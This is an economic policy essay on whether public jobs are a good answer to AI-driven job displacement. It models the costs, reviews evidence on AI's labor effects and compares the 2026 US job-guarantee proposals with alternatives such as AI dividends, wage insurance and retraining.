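The ministry clerk earned 1,500 dollars a month, had a reservation wage of 1,000 and did work worth 600, so the job wasted 400. Suppose automation leaves the clerk with few other offers, and the reservation wage falls to 200 while the work is still worth 600. The work is now worth 400 more than the clerk's time. The clerk gains 1,300 from the job, which costs the government 900 after subtracting the value of the work. Providing the same gain in cash would cost 1,300, so the job is the cheaper way to help.

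Now suppose AI can do the clerk's work for 50 dollars a month. The clerk then adds only 50, because the ministry could replace the work for that amount. The net cost of the job rises to 1,450, of which 1,300 is the clerk's gain and 150 is waste. Giving the clerk 1,300 in cash is again cheaper than providing the job.

The clerk may still be worth more than the software if the public prefers to deal with a person. Let *c* be the cost of having AI do the work, and *h* the extra value that people place on having a human do it. As long as the work is worth doing by machine, the value the clerk adds is

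$$v = c + h$$

If visitors to the ministry value the clerk's presence at 250 dollars a month, *v* is 300, which is more than the clerk's time is worth. Otherwise *v* keeps falling as AI gets cheaper.

AI therefore both strengthens and weakens the case for public jobs, and the net effect depends on which workers it replaces first. If AI replaced private employees first, while laws and old computer systems slowed its use in government, public jobs would be a good bargain for some years. If it replaced office workers everywhere at once, *v* would fall along with *r*.

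*r* may not fall as far as 200, either, because it includes the value of free time, which people may value more as they get richer. Korinek and Lockwood also note that total earnings from work could rise even as the labor share fell, if output grew fast enough. At the other extreme, most of the refugees in Bangladesh would work without pay, but only for a few hours a week.

### Are other offers disappearing?

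The evidence that AI is reducing demand for workers is mixed so far. Wossnig describes layoffs at companies such as Amazon, Meta and UPS, announced alongside record spending on AI, but says researchers disagree about whether job losses are visible across the whole economy. In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues still called AI's economic effects disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They suggest companies need time to adopt the technology and reorganize around it. ITIF thinks governments should not redesign taxes on the assumption that wages will shrink.

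Young workers may be the first to lose jobs to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied Danish records on 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that chatbots had barely changed anyone's pay or hours. AI has improved a great deal since these studies, so they are better evidence of how slowly employers respond than of what current systems can replace.

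The national accounts do not settle the question either. US corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. That would be consistent with income shifting from workers to owners. But consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 5.3 percent, compared with 3.6 percent excluding food and energy, so higher oil prices may have raised some companies' profits.

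If employers mainly stop hiring beginners, averages for the whole workforce will show the change late. Public jobs would then have to help people who have never had a career, as the Civilian Conservation Corps did, more than experienced workers between jobs.

### Work that people want a person to do

Korinek and Lockwood accept that demand for some human services may survive even if machines can do everything. In 2025, Harvard researchers Friis and Riley asked 2,357 Americans about automating 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating about 30 percent of them given AI's abilities at the time. The share rose to 58 percent when the researchers told them that AI would do the work better and more cheaply. Respondents objected on moral grounds to automating 12 percent of the occupations, including caregiving, therapy and religious leadership, however good the machines became.

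These are opinions, and people may choose differently when a human carer costs ten times as much as a machine. But experiments also suggest that it matters who people think is speaking. Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave participants comforting messages written by AI, and they found the same message more empathetic when they believed a person had written it.

Much of this work is already done by the public sector in rich countries, or could be. A government could hire more people to look after the elderly, help in classrooms or visit people who live alone. It would have to choose people who suited the work, because nobody gains much from an unwilling carer. The clerical jobs that Gulf governments hand out are a poor model, because few people care who processes their paperwork.

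Governments have begun to automate this kind of paperwork. In a late 2024 trial, about 20,000 British civil servants used an AI assistant for three months and reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of a working day. Across all the participants, that would equal the working time of about 1,200 full-time staff. A separate evaluation by Britain's business ministry found no clear evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

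The assistant in that trial was much weaker than current AI. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. At that pace, AI could handle tasks about ten times as long by the end of 2026. The 2024 trial is therefore weak evidence of how much of a clerk's job is still safe from automation.

In January 2025, Abu Dhabi announced a plan to automate all its government processes by 2027, at a cost of 13 billion dirhams (about 3.5 billion dollars). The emirate is one of the places where citizens depend most on government jobs. If the plan works, the government will have to keep employing people whose tasks its software can do, give them different work, or find another way to share its oil income.

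### The cost in the United States

The American labor force is about 170 million people, and annual GDP was roughly 32 trillion dollars in mid-2026. If the government employed a tenth of them at 60,000 dollars a year each, the jobs would cost a little over 3 percent of GDP.

| | People employed | Annual cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the US labor force | 17 million | $1.02 trillion | 3.2% |
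| 30% of the US labor force | 51 million | $3.06 trillion | 9.6% |
| Kuwait's public payroll, 2024/25 | About 0.4 million citizens, plus foreign staff | About $50 billion | Over 31% |

Kuwait's share is an IMF estimate. The average Kuwaiti working for the government earns about 63,000 dollars a year, close to the American figure in the table. That pay is almost twice Kuwait's output per resident (about 32,000 dollars in 2024) but only about two-thirds of American output per resident. The United States could therefore employ a much larger share of its residents than Kuwait does and still spend a smaller share of its GDP on their pay.

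These figures cover only salaries. If supervisors, buildings and materials added another half, the totals would be 4.8 and 14.3 percent of GDP. But the government would save on unemployment benefits and get some of the money back in taxes. At the WPA's height, its wages came to about 2 percent of GDP.

If the United States raised all its revenue from a consumption tax, paying the salaries would raise the rate from 37.5 percent to about 42 percent for the smaller program and 52 percent for the larger one. If the government paid them from AI rent instead, and that rent came to 13 percent of output as in Wossnig's simulation, the government would have to take about a quarter of the rent for the smaller program and three-quarters for the larger one. Gulf governments take that much of their oil rent because they own the oil. A 10 percent levy on AI revenue, which raised 3.7 percent of output in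 the simulation, would cover only the smaller program.

The number of jobs would also be hard to control. A $60,000 salary is close to what a typical full-time American employee earns now, so millions of people with private jobs would apply if the offer were open to everyone. Lower pay would attract fewer of them, but it would also replace less of displaced workers' lost income.

The net cost of the larger program would depend on the value of the work. If each person did work worth 20,000 dollars a year, the net cost would fall to 6.4 percent of GDP. If AI reduced that value to 5,000 dollars, the net cost would be 8.8 percent. The government would stand to lose the difference, about 765 billion dollars a year, by hiring 51 million people for tasks that machines could do almost as well.

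## How do the public-job plans for AI displacement compare with the record?

In 2026, several American politicians and one economist proposed public jobs for people who cannot find other work. Their five plans range from a small federal experiment to a permanent right to a job. None is in force, and only two are bills.

Senator Cory Booker introduced the *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (S. 3864) on February 12. It would test a job guarantee, a standing offer of work to anyone who wants it, in up to 15 areas with high unemployment. The bill does not mention AI. The Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee. In the House, Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) on August 6. It would tax AI companies and spend the money on jobs. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

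The billionaire Tom Steyer promised work to everyone "impacted by AI" in *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era*, published in May during his campaign for governor of California. He lost in the June 2 primary, and Steve Hilton and Xavier Becerra advanced to the November election (CalMatters, 2026). Steyer conceded a week after the vote, according to Fox News.

The Working Families Party, a progressive group, wrote a midterm platform called the Working Families Guarantee. It includes a federal program of union jobs, and its supporters include Casar and Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to NOTUS's *The Working Families Party Wants Democrats to Embrace a Jobs Program* (2026). The most ambitious plan is by the economist Pavlina Tcherneva of the Levy Economics Institute, who argues in *After the Wreckage* (2026) that a job guarantee should be permanent.

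| | Booker's bill | House bill | Steyer | Working Families Guarantee | Tcherneva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Federal budget | AI companies | Companies using AI in California | Wealthier Americans | Public funds, no specific tax |
| Who qualifies | Every adult resident of the chosen areas | Adults whom grant recipients hire | Californians "impacted by AI" | Not specified | Anyone who wants a job |
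| Pay | At least the local rate for similar work, plus benefits | At least the legal minimum, plus benefits | "Good-paying," with benefits | Not specified | A national floor, plus benefits |
| Work | Mainly care, clean energy and infrastructure | 17 fields, from child care to local news | Housing, the power grid, wildfire prevention, public services | Not specified | Care, public offices, housing, climate projects |
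| How long | Three years | Permanent jobs get priority | Not specified | Not specified | Permanently |
| Way out | Funding ends; tax credit for private employers who hire participants | Tax rate falls with unemployment; some money for training | Training, but no end date | Not specified | Workers leave for better private jobs |

### Booker's experiment

An area could apply if its unemployment rate was at least one and a half times the national rate, or 6 percent when the national rate is 4 percent. Any adult who lived there when the area qualified could ask for a job, including people who already had one. People who moved in later could not, so the program would not attract newcomers the way public jobs in Spanish cities did.

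Participants would earn the highest of four amounts: a federal wage floor, the state or local minimum, the prevailing local wage for similar work, or the rate in a union contract. The bill gives no dollar figure for the federal floor. It refers to another bill, S. 2823, which it also cites as its model for paid family leave, so one of the two references is probably a mistake. Participants would also get health insurance comparable to federal employees' and up to eight weeks of paid training before each new job.

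The bill requires a rigorous evaluation of the program's effects on private employment, wages, poverty, child health and other outcomes. That could answer some questions the New Deal programs left open. But in England, public jobs appeared to displace many more private jobs over eight years than over four, and the benefits of the Civilian Conservation Corps took decades to appear. A three-year program could end before researchers could detect such effects. The bill also doesn't require a comparison with people who receive the same money in cash.

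### A tax that rises with unemployment

The House bill would tax companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. Let *T* be the market value of all the tokens a company processes (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write), and let *R* be its revenue from AI services. At the starting rates, the company would owe

$$\text{tax} = \max(0.02\,T,\; 0.03\,R)$$

Suppose a company processes tokens worth $10 billion. If it sells $8 billion of AI services, it pays 3 percent of its sales, or $240 million. If it sells only $4 billion and uses the rest of the AI itself, 3 percent of its sales is only $120 million, so it pays 2 percent of the token value instead, or $200 million. A company therefore can't avoid the tax by keeping its AI for its own use.

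These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment above that. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, all the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people, though nobody would have a right to a job. It could spend up to a fifth of the fund on training.

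At the starting rate, every $100 billion of taxable sales would raise $3 billion, enough to pay 50,000 people $60,000 a year if none of it went to training or other costs. Hiring a tenth of the American labor force would take $34 trillion of taxable sales at that rate, more than the country's GDP. The tax could pay for a useful small program, but it would have to be many times higher to replace wages on a large scale.

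In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Casar proposes adjusting the tax rate so that the government creates jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. The bill's measure of unemployment could make that difficult, because it includes people who recently gave up looking because they think there are no jobs, but not most others who leave the labor force. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes a survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, with a larger fall in the share of people working or looking for work in later decades. If displaced workers mostly retired early or stayed at home, the tax rate would barely change.

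Steyer's tax was less developed. It would have charged "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data that a company processed. If the unit were a token, even a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million, while AI companies commonly charge from under a dollar to a few tens of dollars per million. Unless the rate were far lower, the tax would have stopped most of the activity it was meant to tax. A fixed charge also becomes larger relative to the price as AI gets cheaper, a problem the House bill avoids by charging a percentage.

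Other drafts would act only after unemployment rises. *AI Tax Coming* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz planned to tax AI revenue and help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs. A second Schatz bill would start an automatic federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. Free Systems favors such triggers because nobody knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment, and a program designed in a crisis is likely to be worse than one designed beforehand.

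### A permanent guarantee

Economists who favor a job guarantee used to describe it mainly as a buffer. The government would hire more people in a recession, and private firms would hire them back in the recovery. Tcherneva helped develop this idea but now considers it too modest. She argues that insecure jobs are a problem in good years too, and that the ordinary public sector is too understaffed for a guarantee to remain a small addition to it.

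Tcherneva's plan would set a wage floor and include Medicare, Social Security, paid leave and free public child care. The paper mentions $20 an hour, which is $41,600 a year for full-time work. If a ride-hailing driver could get a regular job on those terms, the ride-hailing company would have to improve its offer or lose the driver. Tcherneva sees this pressure on private employers as an intended part of the plan.

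Critics say that such programs create make-work. Tcherneva replies that past programs were mostly short of money and that governments never meant them to last. Some agencies certainly need more staff. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has 433 inspectors for more than 220,000 registered food facilities, as well as thousands of drug and medical-device plants. But an inspector needs training and aptitude, and a government that promises everyone a job must also find useful work for people who have neither.

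### The rival plans

Many politicians would rather give people money or a share in AI companies than public jobs. Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate, proposed an AI Dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public a stake in them through shares (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also called for a public stake in AI, CBS News reports. AI companies have made similar suggestions. Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a fund that gives "every citizen" a stake and Elon Musk's for a "universal HIGH INCOME."

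The case for these plans over public jobs is that they also reach people who care for relatives, study or cannot work, leave people free to take private work, and don't require the government to find tasks for anyone. But the payments could be small at first. If the public's shares were worth $1 trillion and paid out 4 percent a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive about $118 a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that mass unemployment would call for a basic income and a wealth tax, which could pay more.

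Wage insurance costs the government less than a public job because it covers only part of a worker's lost pay, not a full salary. If someone loses an $80,000 job and finds one that pays $50,000, insurance that covers half the difference costs $15,000 a year, and the worker still does a job that a private employer values. The insurance also gives people a reason to accept a new job quickly. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) presents a related plan with cost estimates. Wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find any job, so it suits a moderate disruption better than a collapse in hiring.

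Supporters of retraining also expect private employers to keep hiring. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill, would refund companies 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee. This would help people who still have a job. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would use money tied to AI infrastructure to move workers into stable jobs, with priority for those who have lost work or may soon lose it. Casar supports training too, but compares offering only training during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons to the Titanic's passengers.

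Polls don't show a clear preference between jobs and cash. Common Dreams (2026) reports that in a June 2026 poll for an affiliate of the Working Families Party, 85 percent of working-class voters supported large retraining and apprenticeship programs for workers whose jobs AI changes, but this shows support for training, not for public jobs. In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about a future in which machines did many of today's jobs. About 60 percent favored a guaranteed income for everyone, and 58 percent favored paying people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster or more cheaply. Respondents could support both ideas, and the survey is much older than today's AI.

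### Pay and private employers

The WPA deliberately kept pay low, and its jobs still seem to have displaced private ones. Booker's bill and Tcherneva's plan would both make public jobs more attractive relative to private work than the WPA's were. Benefits matter as much as wages. If health insurance is worth $8,000 a year, a public job that pays $35,000 with insurance is worth more than a private job that pays $40,000 without it.

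In the areas covered by Booker's bill, people could leave private jobs to take public ones. If an area had 7,000 unemployed people and 93,000 workers, and a tenth of the workers preferred the public jobs, those 9,300 people would outnumber the unemployed. The bill forbids using the money to replace existing employees or people who would otherwise do similar work. That should stop a city from firing its gardeners and hiring participants instead, but a restaurant cook could still quit to take a public job.

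Tcherneva argues that this is how the guarantee would raise standards, and the experiment in Andhra Pradesh gives her argument some support. Whether private jobs survive depends on how much workers produce. Suppose a café pays $17 an hour and the government offers $20. If a worker brings in $22 an hour, the café can match the offer and still make money. If the worker brings in only $18, the café loses the worker, and the country gains only if the public job produces more than $18 of value an hour.

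A waiting period, like the nine months out of work that Marienthal's program required, would limit this problem. Steyer's limit to people "impacted by AI" would be much harder to apply, because a company rarely dismisses someone for a single reason, and a graduate who can't find a first job has no lost job to attribute to AI. Warner's bill avoids this difficulty by using labor market data instead of asking each worker to prove that AI displaced them.

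### Who gets in, and how it ends

The House bill is the most likely of the five plans to create protected insiders. It gives priority to permanent jobs, but the tax that funds them raises less when unemployment falls. If the tax supported 100,000 permanent employees in a slump and a recovery then halved its revenue, the agency would have to dismiss people, find money elsewhere or stop hiring. Governments tend to protect current employees and make later applicants wait, as Kuwait and Egypt did.

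Booker's bill avoids this by offering a job to every adult in the area for as long as the program lasts. India made a similar promise, backed by a deadline and an allowance for applicants who got no job in time, but local officials still rationed the work. Booker's bill has neither safeguard, so someone who asked for a job and didn't get one would have little recourse.

The end of Booker's program could also be painful, because all its workers would lose federal funding for their jobs within a short time, in places chosen for their high unemployment. Private employers could claim a tax credit for hiring people who had recently spent at least three months in the program. The credit would help where employers were hiring, but many of China's laid-off workers lived in towns with hardly any other employers. Ending the program gradually, with a pension or benefit for those who found no work, would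 cost more but do less harm.

Tcherneva's guarantee would be permanent, so nobody would suddenly lose a job because the program ended. But it would need open-ended funding, and she does not say where the money should come from. If Congress capped the budget but kept the guarantee, applicants would have to wait for jobs, as Egypt's graduates did.

### Useful work

Every plan that describes the work includes some jobs that people may want humans to do, such as caring for children or the elderly. That makes the plans more promising than the Gulf's clerical jobs. Casar also points to the roads and buildings that the WPA built, though the evidence is weaker for his claim that the program helped end the Depression.

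PRIA reports that under the House bill, a human must perform the main duties of each job. This would prevent a city from hiring someone to sit beside a computer that does all the work. But banning the software does not make a clerk's work more valuable, and the rule could protect the jobs that waste the most labor. Requiring that the public gain something from having a person do the work would be harder to enforce but closer to the purpose.

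Local governments had to pay part of the cost of WPA projects, which gave them some reason to choose useful ones. Under Booker's bill, they would only have to describe any local money they will contribute. A town that pays nothing has little reason to turn down a project of doubtful value. The bill's annual audits would check for misuse of funds, but they could miss an unneeded project whose money was spent properly.

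### Political control

A guarantee limits patronage better than a grant program, because officials cannot easily refuse a job that every resident can claim. Booker's bill also requires a public website for the jobs and a way for workers to challenge a dismissal. The Labor Department would recover money that a local government deliberately or recklessly misused. The main political choice would be which 15 areas to pick, though the unemployment threshold would narrow the options.

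The House bill leaves more to officials, who would choose among competing applications. Grant recipients would then choose whom to hire. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Greg Casar's office, lists unions among the possible recipients, and two large unions that represent public employees back the bill. They may think it is good policy, but they would also have a reason to defend the jobs after they were no longer needed. Grants for local news carry a different risk, because reporters would depend on money from the government they cover.

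The Hatch Act's ban on trading federally funded jobs for political support still applies, but an administration could favor the states it hopes to win. Fixed formulas based on unemployment would make that harder, in the House bill or in any program that grew out of the Working Families Guarantee.
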